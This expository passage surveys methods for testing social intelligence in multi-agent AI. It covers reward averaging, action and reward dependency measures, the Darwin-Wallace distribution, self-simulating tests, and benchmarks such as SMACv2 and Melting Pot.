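R_i is a plain average, so the first step counts as much as the thousandth. The researchers leave open whether to *discount* later rewards, as is usual in reinforcement learning, or to give them more weight, because by then the agents should have worked out how to behave. In 2015, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo asked only for "some kind of utility function" and gave the average as an example.

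*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives reasons to start with the average reward instead of the total. It examines Legg and Hutter's rule that an agent's total reward can never exceed 1. In its example, a robot sees a ball in one of three cells and has to press the matching button, and the reward for a correct press halves each time: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first press is worth as much as all the later ones combined. This favours hasty agents over those that explore first, because there may be little reward left by the time a careful agent understands the environment.

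Averaging doesn't work under that rule, because a total of at most 1 over 1,000 steps averages at most 0.001. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore limited each reward to between −1 and 1 instead of limiting the total. They also wanted random play to average 0, as it does in the Lambda environments. With only positive rewards, a random agent's total would keep growing, so a high score could just mean a long test.

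Discounting would partly restore the emphasis on early rewards. It multiplies the reward at each step by another factor of γ, so with γ = 0.5 the second round counts half as much as the first and the third a quarter as much. In the matching pennies example with equal weights, the agent that always shows heads would then score about 0.67. The pattern learner would score −0.25, because its first two guesses would carry three quarters of the total weight. With γ = 0.9, the pattern learner would be ahead again, at 0.71 against 0.53. The ranking reverses at a γ of about 0.84, so the choice of γ determines which agent counts as more socially intelligent.

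Favouring later rewards has the opposite effect. If the tester ignored the first two rounds, even a four-round game would give all three agents their correct long-run scores. But two rounds are enough only because these agents are simple, and a tester can't know in advance how long an unfamiliar agent needs. Ignoring the early rounds also removes the credit for learning quickly. The plain average does the same in an endless game, where an agent that takes a million rounds to recognise the alternator still gets a perfect score.

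Learning speed surely matters in dealing with others, since a partner may leave, or an opponent may win, before a slow learner has understood them. One solution is to report speed separately from final skill, so that the tester doesn't have to decide how many points of skill fast learning is worth. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a matching pennies test that gives agents time to learn before measuring how well they play, and one version also records how fast they learned.

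### Fixed teams and changing alliances

The agents in a test cannot change teams, but people often have to decide whom to side with and whether to stay loyal. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two suspects each choose whether to stay silent or blame the other. The table shows the researchers' rewards for this game, rounded to two decimals, next to the rewards if the suspects became a team and each received the average.

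| Choices | Separate rewards | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 0.33 each | 0.33 each |
| One blames the other | 1 for the one who blames, −1 for the other | 0 each |
| Both blame | −0.33 each | −0.33 each |

With separate rewards, each suspect does better by blaming the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both blame than if both stay silent. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that a shared reward would let the two cooperate for the best joint result. It would also remove the dilemma, because silence would be the better choice whatever the other did. Members of a team may still have to coordinate, but none can gain by betraying the others, so they don't need to judge whom to trust.

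Alliances can still arise between slots on different teams. Suppose three agents play a zero-sum game, each as a team of one. If two of them join forces and each gain 0.5 at the expense of the third, the formula gives both a higher score. An agent that later breaks the alliance at the right moment also scores higher. The two researchers ask whether a test of pure competition could indirectly measure spontaneous cooperation in this way.

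Whether social skill affects an agent's score depends on the other agents in the population. An agent that is excellent at finding allies gains nothing from this skill if one of the other two players always repeats the same action and the other alternates between actions, because neither can respond to an offer. If the other players could make and break agreements, the skill would affect the score, but we could not tell from the total alone whether an agent did well through its alliances or by playing well alone.

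## How can one tell whether an environment calls for social ability?

The two agents in separate mazes show that rewards can be correlated even when an environment doesn't call for social ability. Nothing social happens in the mazes, but the agents' rewards are perfectly correlated if the tester gives both agents the average of their results, and the correlation is −1 if each agent gets its own result minus the other's.

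Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use the mazes to show that correlated rewards are not evidence of interaction. Matching behaviour isn't evidence either, because it may have a common cause. Two strangers who open their umbrellas at the same moment are probably reacting to the rain. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore propose measures based on substitution, in which the tester replaces the other agents and checks what changes for the evaluated agent.

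### Action dependency and reward dependency

*Action dependency* is how much an agent's actions change when the other agents change. For an agent π in a given slot, it is:

AD(π) = average of Δ(actions of π with line-up u, actions of π with line-up v)

The average runs over all pairs of different line-ups, and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. Δ is a *divergence*, a number that represents how different two things are. The simplest choice is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Action dependency is then the weighted share of pairs for which the agent behaves differently. (The captions in the 2014 report give these two values the wrong way round, but its calculations use 0 for equal behaviour.)

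This measure rules out games that agents share only nominally. In the mazes it is 0, because an agent takes the same route whoever is in the other maze. That holds only if the reward arrives at the end. If the agents ran the mazes repeatedly, a learner might abandon a good route because its partner's failure had halved its reward. Its actions would then depend on its partner, although it still wouldn't know that it had one.

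*Reward dependency* applies the same formula to the agent's expected average reward:

RD(π) = average of Δ(average reward of π with u, average reward of π with v)

It rules out interaction that has no consequences, which ecologists call *neutralism*. Suppose the mazes had a window between them, and each agent waved back whenever the other waved. Their actions would depend on each other, but the waving would not affect the score if each agent were rewarded only for its own escape. A tester needs both measures because the original mazes with averaged rewards have reward dependency without action dependency.

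Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe an environment by averaging each measure over a set of evaluated agents and over the slots. A single agent's value is weak evidence about the game, because an agent that ignores everyone has an action dependency of 0 even in a very social one. The measures also depend on the other agents. If these all behave identically, replacing one with another changes nothing, and both measures are 0 whatever the rules are.

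### Slot reward dependency

Neither measure distinguishes allies from rivals, but *slot reward dependency* does, by correlating the rewards in two slots across line-ups. Its value is 1 for teammates, who always receive identical rewards, and −1 for opponents in a zero-sum game between two teams, unless every match is a tie. A tester who wants to measure cooperation can use it to rule out games that reward only competition.

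A nonzero correlation between the rewards in two slots is not evidence of interaction, since the mazes have correlations of 1 and −1 without any interaction. A correlation of 0 also does not prove that the slots are independent. If the rewards in one slot are −1, 0 and 1 and the matching rewards in the other are 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is 0, although the first reward determines the second.

An average over all pairs of slots can also be misleading. In a zero-sum game of one player against three, the three pairs of teammates each have a value of 1 and the three pairs of opponents each have a value of −1. The average is 0, the same as in a game where no one's rewards are related. Looking at each pair separately is safer.

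The measure also needs several line-ups, because correlation in the usual sense is undefined for a single pair of rewards. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo still assign a value in that case. For example, when two prisoners always blame each other and receive equal rewards, the researchers set the slot reward dependency to 1, their value for complete cooperation.

### Anticipation benefit

Other agents can affect an agent's actions and rewards in much the same way as the weather does. To find out whether it helps to predict them, the two researchers measure how much better an agent does with a particular agent than with one that acts at random. Against an opponent, the *competitive anticipation benefit* is:

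AComp = ½ × (reward against the opponent − reward against a random agent)

For two agents that cooperate, the *cooperative anticipation benefit* compares their joint reward with what each of them earns alongside a random partner:

ACoop = ¼ × (both agents' rewards together − the first agent's reward with a random partner − the second agent's reward with a random partner)

The fractions keep both values between −1 and 1. The researchers call the formulas an approximation, because having a theory of other minds is hard to formalise.

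The formulas don't always exclude environments where anticipating others brings no benefit, although they are meant to. Suppose both agents in the mazes with averaged rewards always escape, while a random agent never gets out in time. Each agent receives 1 when the two are paired together and 0.5 when paired with a random agent. The cooperative anticipation benefit is then ¼ × (2 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.25 because a competent partner raises the average reward, even though neither agent can perceive or anticipate the other.

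### The measures in matching pennies

The earlier matching pennies example shows how the measures can disagree. The evaluated agent tries to match either a constant player, which always shows heads, or an alternator, which switches every round. The table gives worked examples for slot 1, not experimental results. They use long-run rewards and equal weights, with Δ set to 0 when two values are equal and to 1 otherwise. The last row adds an agent that tosses its coin.

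| Evaluated agent | Average reward | Action dependency | Reward dependency | Anticipation benefit against the constant player | Anticipation benefit against the alternator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always heads | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pattern learner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin tosser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern learner is the best player, and its actions depend on its opponent, but its reward dependency is 0 because it beats both opponents equally. Its reward dependency can rise when it does worse. Suppose the population also included a player that repeats heads, heads, tails, tails, which beats the pattern learner in the long run. The pattern learner's average reward would drop from 1 to 1/3, and its reward dependency would rise to 2/3, because two of the three pairs of opponents would give different rewards.

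The agent that always shows heads has the opposite profile. It doesn't react to or anticipate anything, but its anticipation benefit against the constant player is 0.5, the highest value possible in this game, because it happens to show the right side of the coin.

The copier reaches the maximum on all three measures, at least against the constant player, but earns no more on average than the coin tosser. High values therefore don't mean that an agent plays the game well.

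Averaged over the first three agents, action dependency and reward dependency are both 2/3, which describes the game better than any single agent's values do. But if the tester used only pattern learners, the reward dependency would be 0, so the same game can look less social as the agents get better at it. The average for anticipation is less informative because the definition uses each agent's best result against any opponent. All three agents have a benefit of 0.5, which a single easy opponent is enough to produce.

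Even together, these measures are not enough to show that an environment calls for social ability, because lamps could replace both opponents without changing any value in the table. Low values across many evaluated agents are a good reason to reject an environment as a social test, but high values only justify examining it further.

### Chance, random agents and deception

The result depends heavily on the choice of Δ. Suppose an agent looks at its opponent's first move and then repeats it forever. If one opponent starts with heads and another with tails, the agent's two sequences of later moves are completely different, even though it paid attention to each opponent only once. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo compare this to the butterfly effect, in which a tiny early difference has large consequences. The same problem could arise with no other agent involved, for example when a robot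 slips on its first step.

For agents that act partly by chance, the definition avoids this by comparing the probabilities of action sequences. But a tester has to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of games. An agent that chooses each of its 20 actions in a game by tossing a coin can produce 1,048,576 different sequences. If it plays 100 games against each of two opponents, the two sets of sequences will almost certainly have none in common. A tester who simply compared the two sets would wrongly conclude that the agent changes its whole behaviour to suit its opponent.

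The researchers suggest comparing how often each action, or each short run of actions, occurs. This needs less data but can miss real differences. For example, suppose an agent alternates between heads and tails against two opponents, starting with heads against one and tails against the other. It uses every action and every short run equally often in both games, even though it makes the opposite move at each step.

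Rewards raise a similar problem. If Δ can only be 0 or 1, a difference of 0.001 counts as much as the difference between winning and losing every round, and average rewards from real games are rarely exactly equal. The researchers also mention the relative difference, |a − b| / (|a| + |b|), which is only 0.09 for rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 but reaches its maximum of 1 for 0.01 and −0.01.

The random agent is a poor baseline in many games. A competent chess player beats a random mover almost every time, so its reward against a random agent is close to the maximum of 1. Its reward against any other opponent can't be much higher, so its anticipation benefit is about 0 at best, even though chess players spend much of the game working out what the opponent will do. In larger teams, as the two researchers point out, one random player can ruin coordination for everyone, and the benefit then mostly reflects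 that damage.

The researchers also acknowledge that the measures leave out deception and communication. Action dependency measures how others change the evaluated agent, whereas a deceiver succeeds by changing what others do. In matching pennies, an agent could show heads until a learning opponent starts answering with tails, then switch to tails. This would raise its reward, but the measures could not distinguish the trick from ordinary pattern spotting. The trick would not work against the constant player or the alternator, because neither reacts to the agent's moves.

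Agents can communicate through their ordinary actions. To make this easier, the researchers suggest giving them extra actions that other agents see immediately and can treat as signals, rather than a ready-made protocol, which would make the test less universal.

### Playing without looking

Researchers in *multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL), which trains several agents in the same environment, have tried the more direct approach of training agents that cannot observe other agents and seeing how well they do. If they succeed, the task doesn't require attention to others.

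In the matching pennies example, an agent that knows only the round number can do no better than show heads every time. With equal weights, this earns 0.5, while the pattern learner earns 1, so watching the opponent adds 0.5. If the constant player has a weight of 0.9, always showing heads earns 0.9, and watching adds only 0.1. The tester must also hide the rewards during play, because an agent that knows whether it won can work out what its opponent showed.

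*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), then perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperative agents. In SMAC, each agent controls one unit in a battle from the video game StarCraft II, and the team fights units controlled by the game's built-in AI. The researchers trained *open-loop* agents, which receive only their own identity and the current time step as input. These agents cannot see their allies or enemies, so they can only play back a sequence of actions learned in training.

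Overall, the open-loop agents did significantly worse than agents that could see, but on several maps there was no detectable difference. The open-loop agents failed to learn any good strategy on only four of the 14 maps. SMAC used the same units and starting positions in every battle, so a memorised sequence of actions often worked. A team that plays such a sequence may be well coordinated, but its members don't need to watch each other during the battle.

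A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because another algorithm might succeed. Ellis and colleagues used two training algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. On the map 2c_vs_64zg, the open-loop version of MAPPO learned nothing, but the open-loop version of QMIX did well.

Their new version, SMACv2, chooses the units and starting positions at random for each battle, and open-loop agents can no longer learn to win. This shows that agents must observe something, but it could be the enemy or their own position. Ellis and colleagues report that successful agents need information about both allies and enemies, but knowing where an ally is requires much less than predicting what it will do.

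They also define when hidden information makes a task truly multi-agent. One agent must observe something that matters for another's actions, and the other must be unable to observe or infer it. To create such situations, they added a variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it when it is in range. The others have to learn about the enemy from that agent's behaviour.

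### A prediction game that blind agents can play

Even a game that is only about predicting others may not require agents to watch them. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a Prediction Game for four agents. At each step, every agent chooses an action and guesses what the others will choose, seeing only its two neighbours' previous actions. All four share a reward for correct guesses.

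The researchers trained agents with and without memory, and with and without sight. The blind agents received no observations, not even of their own past actions. The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules.

| Agents | Score with their training partners | Score after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Sight and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Sight, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
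| Memory, no sight | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No sight or memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because they had all learned together and settled on conventions, and no one needs to look if everyone always chooses the same action. Even the agents that could see made little use of what they saw. After the replacement, all four kinds did about equally badly. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the reward pools everyone's guesses and two of the four players had changed.

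The researchers then trained new agents with two fixed partners from the start. Each partner repeated an action for a few steps before moving to the next, and began every episode at a random point in its cycle. No convention could work with these partners. Agents with memory learned to predict them, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed.

The rules of the game were the same throughout, so the choice of partners determined whether the game required attention to others. Testing agents that trained together may end up measuring how well they follow a convention. The fixed partners solve this problem, but they are not social, because they never react.

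### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, extended the analysis to 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. A *Dec-POMDP* is the standard mathematical model of a team whose members each see only part of the situation. The researchers trained agents with two common algorithms, with and without memory, and asked four questions about their behaviour:

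1. Do agents with memory earn significantly more than agents without it, and do they use what they remember?
2. Does one agent's history and current observation help to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own history and observation already tell us? (*Private information flow*)
3. Are the actions of two agents at the same moment related, beyond what their current observations explain?
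4. Does one agent's past help to predict a teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate's own past tells us? (*Directed action information*)

The last three use *conditional mutual information*, written I(X; Y | Z), which is how much information X provides about Y when Z is already known. To allow for estimation errors, the researchers shuffled each agent's actions within an episode and repeated the calculation. They counted a relationship as present if the real value was higher than the average shuffled value. The table shows how many scenarios had a positive answer to each question.

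| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Simultaneous actions related | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple moving particles) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX V1 (a faster SMAC) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX V2 (based on SMACv2) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (robots with several controllers) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
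| Overcooked V1 (cooking together) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 (with hidden information) | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on these benchmarks often doesn't require the reasoning they are supposed to test. Their clearest evidence is that memory gave a reliable advantage in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. But memory is not a social ability, since it also helps in a solitary maze, and the researchers note that an agent may use its history only to work out the hidden state of its surroundings.

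A test can also show no advantage from memory because the agents are weak. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to interpret one another's hints. Memory gave no advantage there, and the researchers think this is because their algorithms failed to use it well. They caution that stronger or weaker algorithms could change the results for any scenario.

The other three columns use a looser criterion than the first, so their totals of 26, 24 and 30 are generous. The advantage from memory, in the first column, had to be statistically significant, whereas a relationship in the other three only had to exceed the shuffled average for one agent under one training method.

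A more basic problem with private information flow is that its true value should always be 0. Each agent in these benchmarks chooses its action using only its own history and observation, so if we know both exactly, nothing a teammate privately knows can improve our prediction of that action. Positive values can still appear because the researchers have to approximate the histories and work from limited samples. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, since it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations.

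The measure may still detect something useful. It was positive in 1 of 5 scenarios in the original Overcooked, where agents can see everything, and in 9 of 11 in the second version, whose designers hid information from teammates. The researchers regard this as confirmation that the measure works, but it is safer to conclude that it detects related behaviour without showing why the behaviour is related.

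In MaBrax, for instance, different agents control different parts of one robot's body. All five scenarios had private information flow and directed action information, yet Tessera and colleagues (2025) found that blind agents could make reasonable progress in some. When one leg pushes, the rest of the body moves, so the agents' actions may be related for purely mechanical reasons.

Directed action information leaves out the teammate's latest observation, so it can pick up influence that reaches the teammate through what it has just seen, which makes it useful for studying communication. Of the three MPE tasks, directed action information was highest in the one where a stationary speaker knows the goal and can guide a listener only through a narrow message channel.

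For the same reason, the measure can fail to detect reactions to anything earlier. Suppose the copier and the pattern learner each play matching pennies against a coin tosser. The copier repeats the move it has just seen, so its actions show complete dependence. The pattern learner repeats the move before that, which is already part of its own history, so the measure is 0.

### When agents learn about their partners

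One can also look for signs that a task makes agents learn about their partners. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents with memory in Overcooked, where two cooks make and serve soup. The partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served. The agent could decide which job its partner did, so it benefited from learning what each partner was good at.

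The researchers compared these agents with agents that had no memory, agents that had trained with a single partner, and agents that had met many partners but could not assign their jobs. They tested the agents with partners whose combinations of speeds the agents had not encountered before. Across five kitchens, agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign jobs earned more than the agents without memory and those that had trained with one partner. They were also the best at giving each partner the jobs that partner was faster at.

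To see what the agents had learned, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained *probes*, simple programs that predict a partner's speed from the agent's internal memory. The probes were no more accurate than chance at the start of an episode, but their accuracy rose as the agent worked with its partner. They were most accurate for agents that had met varied partners and could assign jobs, and much less accurate for agents that could not assign jobs.

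Accuracy rose somewhat in all three groups with memory, including the one in which the agents had no control over their partners' work. Information about the partner in an agent's memory is therefore weak evidence that the task requires partner modelling, and the difference between the groups is stronger evidence. Even then, the agents had only learned how fast their partners were at two jobs, and they might have learned the same about two soup machines of unknown speed.

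## How can the amount of social intelligence a test demands be adjusted?

A tester can change how much social ability a game demands by changing who else plays it. In the Prediction Game, for example, agents could ignore the partners they had trained with but had to watch the fixed partners, even though the rules were the same. In the 2014 formula, a tester would make this change by keeping the environment weights the same and changing the line-up weights.

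In matching pennies, the amount of social intelligence demanded varies widely with the opponent, even though the coins and rewards stay the same. An opponent that always shows heads demands almost nothing, and one that alternates demands some skill with patterns. An opponent that learns can exploit the evaluated agent's habits, so the agent has to consider how its own moves look to the opponent. At the low end of this range, the task is no longer social. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that doing well among bacteria or sea sponges has little to do with social intelligence.

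### The circularity problem

To use this control, a tester has to know how demanding each population is, which depends on how able its members are. Measuring their ability takes a social test, which itself needs other agents of known ability. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call this a circular problem. Mazes don't have this problem, because a tester can count the junctions before the test.

Chess uses Elo ratings, which estimate from past results how likely one player is to beat another. These ratings are relative, so if every player became worse by the same amount, nobody's rating would change. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues object to picking opponents at random for a similar reason. It would let a tester compare two agents but would not produce a universal scale.

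### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried to turn the circle into a recursion. They start with agents of unknown ability and let success among those agents decide who fills the next test. They named the result after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both proposed natural selection. It works like this:

1. Pick a random game with slots for m agents. Simple games are more likely, with the same weights of 2^(−K) as in universal intelligence. All agents have the same possible actions and observations.
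2. Fill the slots with random programs, again favouring simple ones.
3. Let everyone play one step, and calculate each agent's average reward so far, R, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. Let each agent die with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are constants. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent with the best possible average has a 1% chance of dying, one with an average of 0 has a 6% chance, and one with the worst average has an 11% chance.
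5. Replace the dead agents with new ones.
6. With a fixed probability c, switch to a new random game but keep the agents.
7. Go back to step 3.

After i steps, each possible agent π has some probability qᵢ(π) of occupying a slot. The *Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree i* gives a game μ with agents π₁ to πₘ this weight:

2^(−K(μ)) × qᵢ(π₁) × … × qᵢ(πₘ)

At degree 0, the agents are random programs. At higher degrees, agents that do well among others become more common, much as mammals are more likely to be found on Earth today than in the Precambrian. Testers can make the test more social by raising i or m.

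The researchers left out bodies, mutation and inheritance to isolate the ability to adapt to other agents. They switched games for the same reason, so that an agent couldn't survive for long by specialising in one.

No program can calculate K, and the computable substitutes would still take far too long. Step 5 is also a problem because Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow the new agents to come from either the original distribution or the current one. For example, an opponent that can predict other players and needs 1,000 bits to describe starts with a weight of 2^(−1000). Suppose, for simplicity, that each kind of agent has a fixed chance of dying.

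If the new agents come from the original distribution, each kind's long-run share is proportional to its starting weight divided by its chance of dying. With the constants above, the best agent can gain at most a factor of 11 over the worst, which hardly matters when the predictor's starting weight is 2^(−1000). If the new agents come from the current distribution, successful agents in effect multiply. In theory, the predictor's share could then grow by about 5% per step, and it would become common after roughly 14,000 steps. But a simulation with a million agents would almost certainly start without any predictors to multiply.

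The researchers suggest using artificial selection rather than running this process. A tester would put existing AI agents into various games, keep those that do best, and use these "certified" agents to build the next, harder test. The researchers acknowledge that a highly intelligent agent might do worse than a less intelligent one at a low level and drop out, so they suggest letting it re-enter at a higher level.

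A more serious problem is that this may not select for social ability at all. Agents survive by collecting rewards, and a better memory or faster planning helps with that too. On the crowded Lambda boards, the trivial follower ignored every other agent and still beat all three learners, so a round of selection there would have kept it. Switching games removes specialists, but it favours fast general learners, which would also do well in an environment with no other agents. Selection may also favour agents that merely suit one another, like the blind agents that shared a convention in the Prediction Game.

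The recursion could therefore produce stronger and stronger populations without the tester knowing what they are strong at. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also found it hard to derive a definition of social intelligence, or a procedure for creating the environments, from the recursion.

### Tests that simulate the evaluated agent

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe noted that measures based on random, mostly empty worlds may miss social intelligence, and they proposed adding other agents. Alexander argues in *Extended subdomains* that the problem affects any test made of simple tasks. For example, the characters that an Atari game controls are simple automatons, and an intelligent character would be far more complex than the rest of the game.

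Alexander doubts that filling the slots from a population solves this. Random programs are almost never intelligent, and building intelligent ones seemed to him nearly as hard as creating general AI. That objection is weaker now that testers can use capable AI models as partners, but his point about fairness still applies. An opponent built from a large neural network may favour evaluated agents that are also neural networks. He compares this to judging a Martian by how well it raises a human baby, which would be arbitrary, while it would be reasonable to judge both species by how well they raise their own babies.

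His solution is to let the test run copies of the agent taking it. An opponent that takes 1,000 bits to describe divides a game's weight by 2^1000. If an instruction such as "the opponent is a copy of the player" takes 10 bits, adding it divides the weight by only 2^10, or 1,024. The instruction can be this short because the evaluated agent supplies the opponent's intelligence.

Alexander proves a general version of this. Let F be a program that takes any agent a and builds a test F(a), such as a game of Breakout with a as the partner. Then a single test F*, about as complex as F, gives every agent a exactly the score it would get on F(a). F* simply runs F on whichever agent is taking the test, so one simple test replaces an infinite family of mostly complex ones.

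Alexander argues that playing against a copy of yourself can still be social, because agents learn and a copy with different experiences can behave differently. He gives a program for rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent starts as a fresh copy of the player. After every round, the copy learns from the result twice and the player learns from it once. He expects the two to develop different personalities, but he reports no results for this game.

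The example also has a scoring problem. In a symmetric zero-sum game, every agent averages 0 against an exact copy of itself, however good it is. The copy's extra training breaks this tie, but it may rank a good learner below an agent that can't learn, because the good learner may lose to its better-trained copy while the other agent still averages 0.

Cooperative games avoid this, because two good cooperators earn more than two bad ones. But copies share habits, so two copies that always step to the left will never bump into each other in a corridor, even if neither can predict what the other will do.

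Simulation also requires that the tester can copy the evaluated agent, so it can't be used to test humans. Alexander notes that even a perfect genetic clone would lack the person's lifetime of learning. Because each agent meets a different opponent, the test demands more social intelligence from more able agents, and two agents with the same score may have passed very different tests.

A test can simulate an agent without being social. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* uses simulation to measure how well agents take account of their own hypothetical behaviour. In one of its environments, a button is present a quarter of the time, and the agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for ignoring it. When there is no button, the environment simulates the agent to find out whether the agent would have pushed one. The agent loses 1 if it would have and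 gains 1 if it would not.

Pushing every button averages −0.5 per turn, and never pushing one averages 0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 over 100,000 steps. The problem is hard, but it involves no other agents. Alexander writes that he and his colleagues don't know how to narrow such environments down to the social ones.

### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, uses populations of agents that the designers trained themselves. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes the design as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". The *substrate* is the physical part of a game (its map, objects and rules). The *background population* is a set of ready-made agents, or bots. The agents under test form the *focal population*, and their score is their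 average reward.

Developers may train their agents on the substrate as much as they like, but the agents never meet the bots before the test. If an agent does well on a substrate with its training partners but badly with the bots, it can't be because the substrate is new. The designers can make the test more or less socially demanding by changing only the bots.

The game Allelopathic Harvest is an example of this. Sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours, and a colour ripens faster the more of it there is. Everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but players earn 2 for their favourite colour and 1 for the others. In one scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that tend to plant green, so the focal players have to give in to a convention they don't like. In another, the bots tend to plant red.

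But a lower score among the green planters is not necessarily a social failure. A green berry is worth half as much to these visitors, so even a perfect player might earn less there. The highest score that agents can reach can change even when the substrate, and therefore the rules, stay the same.

The designers also vary the mix of players. The focal players are the majority in *resident* mode and the minority in *visitor* mode. In *universalization* mode, copies of a single focal agent fill every slot, which is close to Alexander's idea. In a chemistry game, one algorithm's agents did well with their training partners but badly with copies of themselves, because they had specialised in different jobs. Copies can therefore be easy or poor partners, depending on whether everyone should do the same thing.

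The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained groups of agents for a billion steps on each substrate, using three learning algorithms (A3C, V-MPO and OPRE). They also trained *prosocial* versions of the agents, which received the group's average reward instead of their own.

Prosocial training helped agents with some populations and games and hurt them with others. In two coordination games, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well as selfish ones in training but scored closer to random play than selfish ones in the tests. They had met only cooperators in training, so less cooperative bots could exploit them. In Clean Up, where someone has to clean a river so that everyone's berries grow, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

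*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and added games in which players have different roles. In 2021, the algorithm V-MPO came first, OPRE second and A3C third. In the new version, an updated A3C came first, V-MPO second and OPRE last, although OPRE was the only one of the three designed for several agents.

The researchers think A3C rose from last place to first mainly because they had added PopArt to it. PopArt helps an algorithm handle rewards of very different sizes and has nothing to do with social ability. They mention new scenarios and changes in the computing set-up as possible reasons for OPRE's fall.

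A fixed substrate isolates social ability only for agents that can already play the game, and unlimited access to the substrate doesn't guarantee that they can. In 2021, none of the algorithms learned to play the cooking games even with their training partners, so their scores with unfamiliar cooks don't measure social skill.

To compare scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues rescale the scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is meant to be a random agent, and the best an "exploiter" trained directly on the scenario. In 11 scenarios, however, they had no exploiter that beat the random agent. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did best of all because it stayed out of the competent bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

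Developers with access to the substrate can also write rules for it by hand. Twenty-three teams entered a later Melting Pot contest, whose final round used 51 scenarios they had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner used a hard-coded strategy for specific substrates. The paper's ability profiles suggest that top entries did best where cooperation wasn't needed.

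### Other controls and what they add

A tester can also change the degree of common interest, for example by scoring each agent partly on its own reward and partly on the team's average. In the prisoner's dilemma from the 2014 report, let s be the share of the score that comes from the average. If the other suspect stays silent, blaming earns 1 − s and silence earns 1/3. If the other suspect blames, blaming earns −1/3 and silence earns −(1 − s). Silence is better in both cases once s is above 2/3, so raising s from 0 to 0.6 doesn't change the best choice in a single game, but raising it to 0.7 removes the dilemma. Adjusting s can therefore change the kind of problem abruptly instead of changing its difficulty gradually.

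Common interest also makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its own actions earned a reward, as happened with the pooled rewards in the 2012 experiments. Agapiou and colleagues give this as one reason why prosocial agents did worse overall. An agent that understands its partners well may therefore still do badly in a common-interest test because it can't tell which of its actions helped.

Adding agents creates more relationships to track, but it also increases the load on perception, memory and search, as it did for the learners on the crowded Lambda boards.

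In *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues show how much search load alone can affect results. They tested groups of ten agents on a grid version of the Lambda boards. In some groups, the agents pooled everything they saw, and in others, they followed an oracle that knew where Good would go next. They then enlarged the board from about 100 cells to about 900.

| | Small board | Large board |
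|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Group that pools what it sees | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Group that follows an oracle | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Oracle alone | 0.82 | 0.71 |

On the small board, following the oracle worked better than pooling, but on the large board it worked much worse. The agents could follow the oracle only when it was in a neighbouring cell, and they rarely found it on a large board. A tester who used only one board size could easily mistake the effect of board size for a difference in how well the groups cooperate.

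Hiding information can force players to work out what others know or intend. In several Melting Pot games, the result of a meeting depends on what each player is carrying, which the others can't see. In one based on rock-paper-scissors, a player can watch what its opponent picks up and prepare a counter. But players see only nine rows ahead, one behind and five columns to either side, so they also have to explore and remember what they saw. An agent may therefore lose because it forgot what its opponent picked up or because it didn't understand what that meant.

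Unfamiliar partners prevent agents from relying on old conventions, but they also favour agents that learn quickly or have had varied training. Leibo and colleagues note that agents trained together can do well in the tests only if their training covered behaviour similar to the bots'. A partner that is new to one agent may therefore be familiar to another that has trained for longer.

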